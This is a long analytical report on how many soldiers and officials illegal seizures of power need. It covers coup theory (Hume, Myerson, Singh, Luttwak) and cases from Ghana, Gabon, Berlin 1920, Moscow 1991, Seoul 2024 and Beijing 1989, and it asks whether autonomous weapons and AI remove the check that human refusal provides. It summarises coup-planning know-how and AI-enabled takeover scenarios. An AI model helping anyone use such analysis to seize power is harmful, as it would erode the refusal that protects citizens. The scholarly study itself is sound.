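# How many people a seizure of power needs once weapons and logistics are automated

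## What is a seizure of power, and whose cooperation does it need?

A seizure of power is taking or keeping control of a state illegally. This report covers seizures by people who already hold posts inside the state, such as officers who turn their troops on the government, or a president who ignores the limits on his office and has the police behind him. Rebels, revolutionary crowds and foreign armies also overthrow governments, but they bring their own forces. People inside the state have to use the state's forces, so they need the cooperation of the people who serve in them.

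Seizures of power have been rare in established democracies. One explanation is that they need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and can fail if enough of them refuse. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, could weaken this check, as could automated supply, because each machine that does a soldier's job leaves one fewer person who could refuse. How much this matters depends on which people a seizure needs and what it needs them to do.

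### Coups, self-coups and civilian control

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or, less often, other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. Powell and Thyne (2011) settled on this strict definition for their worldwide count, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, after comparing the definitions in fourteen earlier sources. It excludes a revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over bad rations, which was a mutiny because they never challenged the prime minister. It also excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979, which was an invasion. A coup need not involve bloodshed, and most attempts don't.

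Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that test, the Soviet plotters who deposed Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed, while the Mauritanian officers who ended the Taya regime in 2005 succeeded. The Mauritanian officers then banned members of the military from standing in the elections that followed.

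Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, because the press reports them unreliably and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. That is sensible for a dataset, but it also excludes coups that officers considered and then dropped because they expected their colleagues to refuse. A count of attempts therefore cannot directly show how many seizures the fear of refusal has prevented.

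In a self-coup, a leader already in office uses the state's forces to escape legal limits on his power. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 with a vote of confidence from the assembly, then dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne judge those first steps constitutional, but treat his later attempt to gain control beyond the constitution as a self-coup. They removed 52 such events from their list because a leader cannot unseat himself. Most coup statistics that follow their approach therefore omit seizures by leaders who already give the orders.

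Civilian control is the rule and habit that armed forces obey the lawful civilian government and stay out of deciding who governs. It requires more than not staging coups. In 2008, during mass protests in Thailand, General Anupong bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai to step down. Powell and Thyne class this as lawful pressure rather than a coup, but it still breached civilian control because the head of the army was telling an elected leader to go.

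### Why rulers depend on the people who obey them

The idea that rulers need willing followers is much older than the study of coups. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume asked how the few govern the many so easily when force is always on the side of the governed. He concluded that rulers have nothing to support them except opinion, and he thought this held for military despotisms as well as for free governments. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his armed guards, the mamelukes or the praetorians, "like men, by their opinion".

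Hume used "opinion" to mean two kinds of belief. One is that the government brings general advantage and that no other government the people could easily set up would do better. The other is that the rulers are entitled to their power and people to their property. A government is secure, he wrote, when the belief in its advantages prevails among the people at large or only "among those who have the force in their hands". The second case is the important one for coups, because the opinion that matters is then that of the soldiers rather than the whole nation.

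Soldiers may obey out of fear, but Hume argued that a tyrant with no source of authority but fear would frighten nobody, because one man's bodily strength reaches only a little way. Any further power he has comes from each subject's own opinion or from "the presumed opinion of others". A soldier may despise the ruler and still obey because he expects the man beside him to obey. Such obedience can continue after real support is gone, but it can also end quickly. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that a government's superiority in arms lasts only as long as soldiers and police are prepared to use their weapons on command. She pointed to the Hungarian Revolution, in which weapons passed from the government's side to the rebels within hours.

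Hume explained why a ruler needs followers but said little about why followers should trust a ruler. The economist Roger Myerson built a mathematical model of that problem. In Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, rivals fight for an island that yields its ruler a revenue R. Each rival relies on captains who bring units into battle. A leader with *n* captains, facing a rival with *m*, wins with probability

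p = nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ)

where *s* sets how strongly extra numbers tell. Each battle costs a captain *c*. Challengers arrive at random at an average rate λ, and everyone discounts future income at a rate δ. A captain will fight only if his promised income, paid for as long as his leader rules, is at least

c(δ + λ) / p

so a leader with poor chances has to promise each captain more.

Myerson worked an example with R = 90, c = 5, δ = 0.05, λ = 0.2 and s = 1.5. In equilibrium, where no leader could gain by recruiting a larger or smaller force on the eve of battle, each side has 30 captains. The sides are evenly matched, so p is one half and each captain must receive 2.5. Together the captains take 75 of the 90 in revenue, or 83 per cent.

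After victory, with no challenger in sight, the ruler no longer needs his captains and can stop paying them. In Myerson's example, a ruler can expect a payoff of 360 if he cheats everyone and keeps all the revenue until the next challenger arrives, but at most about 109 if he keeps his promises. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him. Myerson's solution is a court, where the captains meet, learn when the leader has cheated one of them and can bring him down. Cheating then earns the ruler nothing, so his promises become credible. An absolute leader, who deals with each captain separately, cannot raise any force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

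A leader also needs a minimum number of captains. If a rival has 30, joining a leader who will have about six or fewer makes no sense, because the pay they would require exceeds the island's entire revenue. Each captain's choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to choose, which is a form of Hume's "presumed opinion".

Myerson chose these numbers for illustration, so 30 is not an estimate for any real state. His result about trust is more general, but it applies best to a leader who is still seeking power. Rulers such as Stalin terrorised their own courtiers and survived. Myerson treats them as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them, and he notes that a newcomer cannot recruit by threats alone because he does not yet have the power to carry them out. A president planning a self-coup already has some of that power, so he may need less trust than a rebel colonel.

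In Myerson's model, a recognised ruler hardly needs force between battles. Two peasants arrive at the same ripe field, and if both claim the harvest, they fight and both lose. The ruler names one of them, and the other gives way because he expects the named peasant to claim the harvest, so no soldier has to be there. This is a good account of why people follow an established government, but it understates what daily rule requires. A modern state also needs people to assess taxes, keep the electricity on and staff the courts.

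### Three groups of people

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie recognized that the number of people behind a ruler depends on where one stops counting. He wrote that only four or five people keep a tyrant in place, but the half-dozen who have his ear have six hundred who profit under them, and the six hundred maintain six thousand more. For a seizure of power, it helps to count people by the tasks they perform.

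- **Active participants** carry out the seizure.
- **People who must stand aside** could stop the seizure but do not act.
- **People needed to rule afterwards** do the work that keeps the new rulers in power.

A plot can fail because it lacks support from one group, even if it has enough from another. In 1962 Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, attempted a coup with civilian members of the government, but it failed because he could not gain support throughout the military.

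The largest of the three numbers can be more than a hundred times the smallest. Orvania, an invented country, has three million inhabitants and 120,000 people on the public payroll, including 10,000 soldiers and 6,000 armed police. A colonel takes over the capital with 300 soldiers, while another 4,500 soldiers and police are close enough to intervene in the first days. Over the following year, the new government needs about 40,000 of the people on the payroll to collect taxes, run hospitals and power stations, and patrol the streets. So the colonel needs 300 people to act, 4,500 to not intervene, and about 40,000 to keep working.

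Other assumptions would give other numbers, and the size of a group is a poor guide to how hard its cooperation is to get. Standing aside requires little of anyone. An officer who dislikes the colonel but cannot tell who will win has good reason to stay in barracks, and his hesitation helps the colonel as much as his approval would. The cooperation of the 4,500 may also depend on very few decisions. If they serve in nine units and the troops do whatever their commanders do, the colonel has to worry about only nine officers, but he has to worry about thousands of people if soldiers judge for themselves.

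Some refusals matter more than others, too. A unit of 500 willing to fight might defeat the colonel in a night, while 500 absent tax clerks would hardly trouble him. The groups also overlap, since the colonel needs the police who stayed home during the coup to return to work the week after.

If Orvania's president attempted a self-coup, the first number would probably fall, because he already holds the office. The people who must stand aside would then include judges and legislators with the legal standing to object, and he would still need the 40,000.

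### The many-hands argument

The usual explanation for the rarity of coups in established democracies can now be set out in steps.

1. A seizure of power needs the cooperation of many people.
2. Many of those people hold norms against illegal seizures and will refuse to cooperate.
3. The people behind the seizure cannot easily replace those who refuse.
4. The seizure therefore fails, or the people who might have planned it foresee the failure and never try.

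The first three are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. Together they give many separate people a distributed veto, the power to make a seizure fail by refusing to take part.

The first premise is weakest for active participants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, makes a modern version of the many-hands argument but accepts that a few battalions have been enough where they could keep other forces from intervening. If a seizure needs many people, most of them belong to the other two groups.

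On the second premise, Forethought says that mature democracies rarely see attempted military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions "and expect others to do the same". But expectations can affect soldiers' choices separately from loyalty. A soldier who cares nothing for the constitution will still refuse if he thinks everyone else will, since nobody wants to be on the losing side of a coup, and even a loyal soldier may give in if he believes the rest have already joined. Norms held by some soldiers can therefore lead many to refuse, and self-interest alone could produce the same refusals. Forethought doesn't test its loyalty explanation against this alternative.

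Myerson's model supports the third premise. Replacements must also trust the leader, and if an absolute leader cheats a captain and hires another, the new captain will want to be paid before he fights. A simpler reason to accept the premise is that a colonel who loses half his battalion to refusals must find substitutes within hours, from a population that largely shares the views of those who refused.

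Automation weakens the first premise, that a seizure of power needs many people. Hume's emperor had to win over his guards because guards have opinions. Arendt thought only robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely", could remove this need, and Forethought now makes the same claim about advanced AI. The second premise could still hold. The people who remain may be as loyal to the law as their predecessors, but there may be too few of them to stop a seizure. The third premise weakens along with the first, because a machine that can do a soldier's job can also replace a soldier who refuses. Myerson's bargain would also become unnecessary, since a leader would not need to promise a machine a share of the revenue or let it judge him.

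Even a tyrant with a robot army depends on the people who build, program and maintain the machines. Roger Berkowitz made this point about drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He did not find it very reassuring, because he thought programmers and electricians could justify their work to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents could justify arresting and killing dissenters. That is plausible, though he offered no evidence for it. His doubt concerns the second premise, because it is about whether the technicians would refuse, and it leaves open how many of them a ruler would need.

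## How few people have carried out coups, and why did others stand aside?

Forethought's remark that a few battalions have been enough to carry out a coup is, if anything, too cautious. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, and each of Forethought's three examples began with fewer. Citing the political scientist Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Forethought gives 150 soldiers for Gabon in 1963, 60 for Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 for Ghana in 1981. These numbers are roughly right for the people who made the first move. But the Gabonese coup happened in 1964 and soon failed, and the Ghanaian figure leaves out most of the people who carried out the coup.

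### Three small coups

On the night of 17 February 1964, about 150 Gabonese soldiers, gendarmes and police took over the presidential palace in Libreville and dragged President Léon M'ba from his bed at gunpoint. The whole army had about 600 men. Lieutenant Essone, who led its First Company, had joined the plot only that day, and he told his troops they were going on ordinary night manoeuvres. Some of the 150 therefore probably did not know at first that they were taking part in a coup, so the number who knowingly chose to was probably smaller. Nobody fired a shot. The senior officers stayed in their houses, and the plotters interpreted the public's calm as approval.

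The plotters had apparently not considered France, which had signed a treaty with Gabon in 1960. President de Gaulle sent paratroopers, who toppled the provisional government on the night of 19 February 1964 and put M'ba back in office. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* dates the coup to 18 February and records it as a failure, and it also fails Powell and Thyne's seven-day test. A hundred and fifty people were able to take power because other Gabonese stood aside, but they lost it when France intervened.

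Forethought's figure for Dahomey holds up. On 17 December 1967 two officers, Maurice Kouandété and Mathieu Kérékou, toppled President Christophe Soglo with about 60 other soldiers, in a country whose army had roughly 1,500. This small group could remove a president but could not make the rest of the army accept Kouandété as his successor. Kouandété was also unpopular with the public and unsure how to use the presidency, and France refused to recognise him or send aid. Two days later he made Alphonse Alley, a well-liked officer whom he had earlier put under house arrest, provisional president. In 1969 Kouandété, by then chief of staff, overthrew another president, but the army would not recognise him and he had to share power with two other officers.

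Eight former soldiers started the coup in Ghana described in Meredith and Duodu's *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, a newspaper dispatch from January 1982, but many more troops joined before it succeeded. The army had dismissed all eight for bad behaviour. After a dance at Burma Camp, a military base outside Accra, they seized three armoured cars and drove around the camp calling for support. They met with little response at first, and they shot dead an officer who tried to reason with them. Several hours later, word spread that the man behind the plot was Jerry Rawlings, a former air force officer who had led a coup in 1979 and then handed power to an elected government. The men of the camp then joined in, and troops took the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station. President Hilla Limann's government collapsed without a fight.

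Limann had received a warning of the plot, including its date, but had made no special preparations. Talking Drums (1983), a magazine that portrayed him as hopelessly inept, also put the number who started the coup at "about eight", and blamed him for failing to mobilise the armed forces against them. Eight or ten is therefore a fair count of the people who began the attempt, but far more carried out the coup. The eight were not serving soldiers, so the attempt became a coup, in the sense of a seizure from inside the state, only when the garrison joined it.

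Rawlings had attempted a coup before with almost the same number of men. In May 1979 he and six other soldiers moved against General Fred Akuffo's military government. According to ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, all seven were arrested and convicted. Other soldiers then helped Rawlings escape, and on 4 June he led the overthrow of that government. By December 1981, when eight men set off a successful coup, Rawlings was famous and many soldiers admired him.

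Larger forces have not consistently done better. Major General Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961 with about 3,500 of the country's 600,000 troops. The plotters against Gorbachev sent about 4,000 soldiers into Moscow in 1991 and failed. In Turkey in 2016, by the general staff's count, more than 8,000 military personnel took part in a coup that failed overnight.

| Coup | People who carried it out | Approximate size of the armed forces | Outcome |
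|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, May 1979 | 7 | Several thousand | Failed |
| Ghana, December 1981 | 8 to 10 at the start, then much of a garrison | Several thousand | Succeeded |
| Dahomey, 1967 | About 60 | 1,500 | Succeeded, but the leader gave up the presidency after two days |
| Gabon, 1964 | About 150 | 600 | Took the capital, but French troops reversed it two days later |
| South Korea, 1961 | About 3,500 | 600,000 | Succeeded |
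| Soviet Union, 1991 | About 4,000 | 3 to 4 million | Failed |
| Turkey, 2016 | More than 8,000 | 570,000 | Failed |

Seven cases cannot show how the chance of success varies with the number of participants. Writers cite the smallest successful coups because they are surprising, and lists of attempts omit the many small plots that the police broke up in advance. The table does show that a coup can succeed with active participants numbering well under 1 per cent of the armed forces. In each successful case, the rest of the forces could have crushed the plotters if they had acted together.

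### A coup as a coordination problem

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh offers the best-known explanation of why other officers stand aside. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the side with more supporters in the army wins. Each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Most officers want above all to avoid a fight inside the army and to avoid ending up on the losing side, so each tries to work out who will win, and joins that side or at least keeps out of its way.

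Singh uses a standard model from game theory called the battle of the sexes. Two battalion commanders must each choose a side. One prefers the coup and the other prefers the government, but both would rather agree than fight each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each values agreement on his preferred side at 3, agreement on the other side at 2, and a split at 0. If the loyal commander thinks his colleague will back the coup with probability *p*, then backing the coup is worth 2*p* to him and backing the government is worth 3(1 − *p*). He will back the coup whenever *p* is above 0.6, although he would have preferred the government to win.

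More generally, if he values his preferred outcome at *a* and the other at *b*, he changes sides when

p > a / (a + b)

Stronger loyalty makes an officer harder to move. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, he needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. He will still move if he is sure enough, as long as *b* is above zero. If *b* is zero or less, he finds life under the plotters no better than a fight with his colleagues, and he will resist whatever he expects others to do. The model does not show how many such officers a real army has.

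With more officers, a slight change in one officer's caution can determine whether all of them accept a coup or none do. In Orvania, the invented country from the previous section, a colonel holds the capital with 300 soldiers while the commanders of nine other units decide what to do. Suppose one commander will accept the colonel as soon as he announces that he is in charge, another will once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the most reluctant, who waits for the other eight. Then all nine accept the colonel, one after another. But if the most willing commander also waits for a colleague to accept, none of them do.

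This is why the radio station matters so much in Singh's account. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is information that everyone has, everyone knows everyone else has, and so on. If the colonel telephoned the nine commanders one by one, each would know what he had claimed but not whether the others had heard it or believed it. A broadcast reaches them all at once, and each knows the others are listening. If it convinces them that the others have already accepted the colonel, each has a reason to do the same, and his claim can become true because they believed it. Seizing important buildings has a similar effect, since everyone can see the soldiers outside the presidential palace and take them as evidence that the president has lost control.

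The theory also explains why few people die in most coups. In long interviews, Ghanaian officers told Singh that commanders do not like to sacrifice their men for a lost cause or have them fire on fellow soldiers. Once the likely winner is clear, the other side gives up. Marshall's list records no deaths in the successful coups in Ghana in 1972 and the Gambia in 1994, but 27 in Ghana in 1966.

### Evidence for and against Singh's account

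Singh supports the argument with a statistical study of coup attempts around the world and detailed histories of successful and failed coups in Ghana. Mitchell Sutton, a strategic analyst who reviewed the book for *Australian Outlook*, praised the quality of the data and noted that the interviews included bystanders as well as participants. The bystanders' accounts are valuable because a coup depends on such people, and most other accounts come from those who led or suppressed it.

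The clearest statistical pattern is that coups led by higher ranks succeed more often. Singh compares coups by top commanders, the middle ranks and the lower ranks, and finds that those from the lower ranks are especially likely to fail. Other research agrees that attempts led by top commanders succeed much more often than the rest. The coordination account explains this well. Soldiers obey a general because they expect others to, while a sergeant who announces that he is in charge has to overcome everyone's doubts. Senior commanders can also settle matters among themselves beforehand. De Bruin, in a passage that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, notes that plotters who can coordinate extensively in advance may not have to move any troops and can just announce that they have taken power. The only active participants could then be the people at one meeting.

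A general also commands more weapons than a sergeant, so the pattern of ranks does not by itself show that expectations matter more than force. Ghana in 1981 is better evidence. Eight men with three armoured cars were too weak to defeat the garrison, which had several hours to stop them, but the garrison joined them when it heard that Rawlings was involved. The soldiers may have had reasons to join besides expecting him to win. Brittain, in *Ghana’s Precarious Revolution*, describes the coup as an outburst of rage and despair by the rank and file, with immediate support from the urban working class. If so, many soldiers joined because they wanted Limann gone, and a coordination model in which soldiers mostly care about being on the winning side misses part of the explanation.

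The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz presses this objection in *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, her review of Singh's book for The Strategy Bridge. She suggests that plotters may be able to broadcast a convincing message, or even reach the microphone, because soldiers already think the government illegitimate. Against a popular government, they would have nothing convincing to broadcast. She also points to cases that fit Singh's theory badly. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, a private news channel and a major newspaper, and the coup still failed. In Ghana in 1967, conspirators gained control of the messages and confused the senior officers. Singh treats this as a near success, but mid-level officers loyal to the government then arrested the conspirators, and Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty prevailed over coordination.

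Singh replies that the quality of the message matters as well as control of the transmitter. He argues that Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela had wide support but the plotters sent out a garbled message. He also explains the failure of the 1991 Soviet coup, which all the high-ranking officers supported, by how the plotters communicated. Both readings are plausible, but one can call any message good after a success and bad after a failure, so the claim needs a measure of the message that does not depend on the outcome. Without one, the evidence supports the weaker conclusion that officers' expectations of one another matter a great deal and that broadcasts are one of several things that shape them.

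### Luttwak's handbook

Strategist Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), the revised edition of a handbook first published in 1968, explains how a small force can take over a state. In a coup, the plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to separate the government from the rest. Most of the armed forces don't have to support the plotters, only stay out of their way until the change looks final.

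Luttwak and Singh agree that the people who stand aside decide the outcome, but disagree about why they do so. Luttwak thinks other units stand aside mostly because they learn of the coup too late or cannot reach the capital. Singh thinks they could act but do not expect enough others to join them. Gabon has elements of both, because the president was already a prisoner by the time anyone outside the plot understood what was happening. Ghana in 1981 fits Singh's explanation better, since the men of Burma Camp knew about the armoured cars for hours and had the means to stop them.

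One of Luttwak's conditions for a coup to work is that only a small part of the population takes part in politics, so that most people have little reason to resist a change at the top. This helps explain why the public matters in established democracies, though a claim about whole societies is harder to test than one about battalions. The practical advice in coup handbooks like his has also had little testing. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, observed that they tell plotters to capture the leader, but that researchers had not yet checked whether capture makes success more likely.

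### How often coups succeed

By October 2024 the updated version of Powell and Thyne's list contained 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded. They were spread over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about four attempts for every hundred country-years. Coups have become less common in recent decades, and according to Forethought they tend to happen in countries that combine elements of democracy and autocracy.

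A success rate of one half can give the wrong impression. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, points out that plotters choose when to move. In the simplest version of the idea, success brings them a gain *G* and failure a loss *L*, and they attempt a coup only when their chance of success is above

L / (G + L)

If plotters would lose as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding, they wait for an even chance of success. If they would lose three times what they would gain, they wait for a 75 per cent chance. Plotters who act as soon as they reach this threshold will succeed about that often, whether the government is strong or weak. On this view, the success rate measures how much risk plotters accept. It is a poor guide to the chances of a typical colonel, who would probably fail and therefore does not try. The model also explains how attempts can fall sharply while the success rate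 barely changes. If new technology made seizures easier, the model would predict more attempts but about the same success rate.

Differences between countries suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Since 1950, Haiti has had 13 attempts, nine of them successful, while Sudan has had 17 with six successes and Venezuela 13 with none. If every attempt had an even chance of success, 13 attempts would all fail about once in 8,000 times. Venezuela's record is less surprising because it was picked as the most extreme case, but even among a hundred countries with 13 attempts each, the chance that any would fail every time is only about 1 per cent. Either Venezuelan plotters accepted much worse odds than others, or they repeatedly misjudged their chances.

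In sub-Saharan Africa, too, fewer than half of coup attempts succeeded between 1985 and 2001. The Wilson Quarterly's *King Coup* reports that the political scientist Patrick McGowan counted 21 successes and 41 failures, a success rate of 34 per cent. In most other regions, only a few coups had succeeded since the mid-1980s. Africa has remained the main centre of coups. Duzor and Williamson's *Coups in Africa*, written after the takeovers in Niger and Gabon in 2023, lists seven African countries where military figures had seized power within about three years. Latin America has a longer history of coups, and Lehoucq's *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (2026) uses a new dataset of more than 320. That is about two thirds of Powell and Thyne's total for the whole world, so the two lists probably differ in the years they cover or in what they count as a coup.

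Capozza also disagrees with part of the usual picture of bystanders, because in his model an officer who waits too long risks a purge by the winners and so hurries to choose a side. The hesitant officer in Orvania had good reason to stay in barracks, assuming nobody would punish him for it. Where new rulers purge those who did not help them, staying in barracks is dangerous too, and a small force that looks likely to win may gain active supporters as well as bystanders. Capozza also argues that a faction's strength depends on its arms, its place in the chain of command and its closeness to the centre, and that numbers alone add nothing. His results come from a model, but they fit Ghana, where a group of eight men grew to a garrison within a night.

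### Whose refusal counts

These cases show that most of the people whose cooperation a seizure of power needs don't have to do anything. On the night of the Ghanaian coup, nearly everyone at Burma Camp at first declined to join, and eight men kept the coup going for hours. The many-hands argument therefore depends on soldiers opposing a coup, not just refusing to take part.

The argument's second premise, that many will refuse, therefore has to be strengthened to mean that enough people will refuse to stand aside, which is more dangerous than refusing an order. The officer at Burma Camp who tried to reason with the men in the armoured cars did so alone and was killed. An officer who expects other units to come to his aid runs a much smaller risk, so resistance depends on expectations as much as acquiescence does. In Ghana, officers faced eight plotters and expected one another to stand aside.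 If eight dismissed soldiers drove armoured cars around a base in Denmark and called for a change of government, every officer there would expect the others to treat them as criminals, and somebody would arrest them.

Automated weapons could reduce the number of active participants from dozens or hundreds to a few, but the small coups suggest that this number was seldom the main obstacle. Automation would matter more if it removed the people who could intervene or left them without the means to do so. Eight men needed a garrison to change its mind, but if machines had replaced most of the garrison, the outcome would have depended on who could command the machines.

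## When has refusal stopped a seizure, and were norms the reason?

The men at Burma Camp could have stopped eight plotters, but let them drive around for hours. Seizures of power collapsed in Berlin in 1920, Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024 when people whose cooperation they needed refused it. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against protesters, and the army carried out the crackdown without him. The crackdown was not a coup, because the rulers who ordered it were already in power, but it is the best-documented case of a senior officer's refusal failing to stop an operation.

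### Berlin, March 1920

On the night of 12 March 1920, Hermann Ehrhardt marched a naval brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men towards Berlin. The government had ordered the brigade to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops in and around the capital, wanted to keep the brigade and remove the government. His civilian partner was Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official after whom the putsch (German for "coup") is named.

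At one in the morning, the defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked his senior commanders to defend the government quarter, and all but two refused. Some said the troops would not understand an order to fire, and others said regular units could not beat Ehrhardt's men. General Hans von Seeckt reportedly said of the German army that "Reichswehr does not fire on Reichswehr". This refusal, the first of the putsch, helped the plotters. The president and most of the ministers fled the city about ten minutes before the brigade arrived, leaving behind a call for a general strike.

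Kapp had the capital, and the army was standing aside, but he could not find enough people to run the country. Several well-known conservatives declined his offers of ministries. Most civil servants would not cooperate, and lower-ranking ones joined the strike. It began in Berlin on 14 March, spread across Germany the next day and drew in up to 12 million workers. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity. No newspapers appeared, and military units in the city could reach one another only by courier. Kapp promised elections and then threatened strikers with death, but they stayed out. On 17 March he gave up. Lüttwitz tried to carry on alone, but his commanders deserted him and he resigned on 18 March.

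The refusal was broad but not universal. Officials in the eastern provinces accepted Kapp's authority, and many senior officials elsewhere sympathised with him and waited to see what would happen.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. The next day they sent troops and 350 tanks into Moscow. Most of these troops went where their commanders sent them. The plotters' main opponent was Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then a Soviet republic. Alpha Group, a KGB commando unit of perhaps 500 men, surrounded his country house but did not arrest him, and he got to the Russian parliament building, known as the White House. Crowds built barricades around it.

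On the afternoon of 20 August the plotters decided to storm the building with the commando units Alpha and Vympel, paratroopers, riot police and three tank companies. Viktor Karpukhin, who commanded Alpha, and Alexander Lebed, a deputy commander of the airborne forces, walked among the crowd to judge whether an attack was possible. Karpukhin and Vympel's commander then urged the KGB general planning the attack to cancel it, saying it would end in bloodshed. Lebed, with the consent of his superior Pavel Grachev, secretly told the defenders to expect the assault at two in the morning.

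About an hour before then, three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles in a nearby tunnel. Alpha and Vympel never moved, and the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow. The plotters dissolved their committee later that day.

These officers argued, stalled and leaked rather than mutinying, which was enough because the plan depended on a few specialised units. Much of the evidence comes from people who had good reason to say they had opposed the coup once it had failed. Karpukhin later claimed to have disobeyed an order to arrest Yeltsin, but others have questioned his account. Grachev had helped to prepare martial law only days earlier. But if he and Lebed did help the defenders, the high command was less united behind the coup than Singh assumes in explaining its failure.

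### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted a self-coup by declaring martial law on television. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly votes for it, so Yoon had to stop the lawmakers from meeting. Helicopters brought armed soldiers to the Assembly while police blocked the entrances. According to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*, 190 of the 300 lawmakers still got in and voted unanimously to lift the order within three hours, and Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring martial law. A majority of 300 is 151, so the soldiers needed to remove only 40 of the 190 to prevent a majority.

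South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, said the lawmakers succeeded because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon telephoned and ordered him to break in and drag out the people inside, and that he did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander told him to remove lawmakers, and that he told troops still on their way not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Both men had obeyed the order to deploy. Kwak was facing prosecution when he testified, which gave him a reason to stress his reluctance, and Yoon denied giving such an order.

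The Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The judges treated his decision to send troops to the Assembly as the core of the case (The Dong-Ilbo, *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection*, 2026). They also punished people who had obeyed, sentencing the national police chief to 12 years and the Seoul police chief to 10, but acquitted two other defendants for lack of evidence (Koo, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). The judgment is not final, and the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

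Courts have also found that officials cooperated with Yoon before that night. In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for secretly sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) adds that the former head of military counterintelligence received 10 years in the same case. Any doubts in the chain of command did not stop the operation, though few people in it can have known the purpose of the flights.

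### Beijing, May 1989

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, China's largest and best-trained group army, based about 90 miles from Beijing. In mid-May 1989, while students occupied Tiananmen Square, his superiors told him orally to bring his troops into the capital to enforce martial law. Accounts differ on where they spoke and exactly what he answered. In one, he demanded a written order. In another, he asked whether Zhao Ziyang, the Communist Party's general secretary, had approved the operation, and refused when he learned that Zhao had not.

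The authorities arrested Xu and put new commanders in charge of the 38th, which then played a major part in the crackdown. The leadership had mobilised at least 22 divisions from 13 armies. Troops reached the square on the night of 3 June, more than two weeks after Xu's refusal. A military court tried him the following year (on 17 March, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial*, 2025), and he served five years in prison.

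A six-hour video of the trial appeared online in November 2025. It records the reasons Xu gave in court, years before he could have had any political motive to improve them. He said the students were mixed in with the general public, a reason that Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) highlights. He also argued that the national legislature needed to deliberate on an order of this kind, and said he did not want history to judge him a sinner. Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* (2025) describes his defence as a mixture of conscience and professional judgement.

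### What makes a refusal effective

| Case | Who refused | Who knew of it | Time available to replace them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1920 | Most civil servants and up to 12 million strikers | The whole country | Four days, with no replacements to be had | Kapp could not govern |
| Moscow, 1991 | Commanders of two commando units, two airborne generals | One another, and in part the defenders | Less than half a day | No assault took place |
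| Seoul, 2024 | A lieutenant general, a colonel and soldiers who moved slowly | Their own units, while the public watched the events live | Less than three hours | The Assembly voted |
| Beijing, 1989 | One major general | A small circle of leaders and officers | More than two weeks | Other officers led his troops |

An effective refusal usually comes early, before other people have committed themselves and find it hard to go back. But a refuser whom his superiors can replace does more damage if he refuses just before they need him. In Beijing, Xu refused before any of his soldiers had moved, which gave the leadership time to replace him. The Moscow commanders refused in the last hours, when the plotters could no longer train or brief another unit for the assault. In Seoul there was little difference between refusing early and refusing late, because the outcome depended on one vote.

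Refusal can work when replacing the people who refuse takes longer than those giving the orders can wait. If the president of Orvania needs a building cleared within three hours and it takes six to find and brief another unit, one colonel can stop him by refusing. If the president has two weeks, the same refusal only delays him by about six hours. The number of people who refuse matters mostly because more of them take longer to replace. Kapp could not have replaced 12 million strikers in a year, but Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, had to replace only one general.

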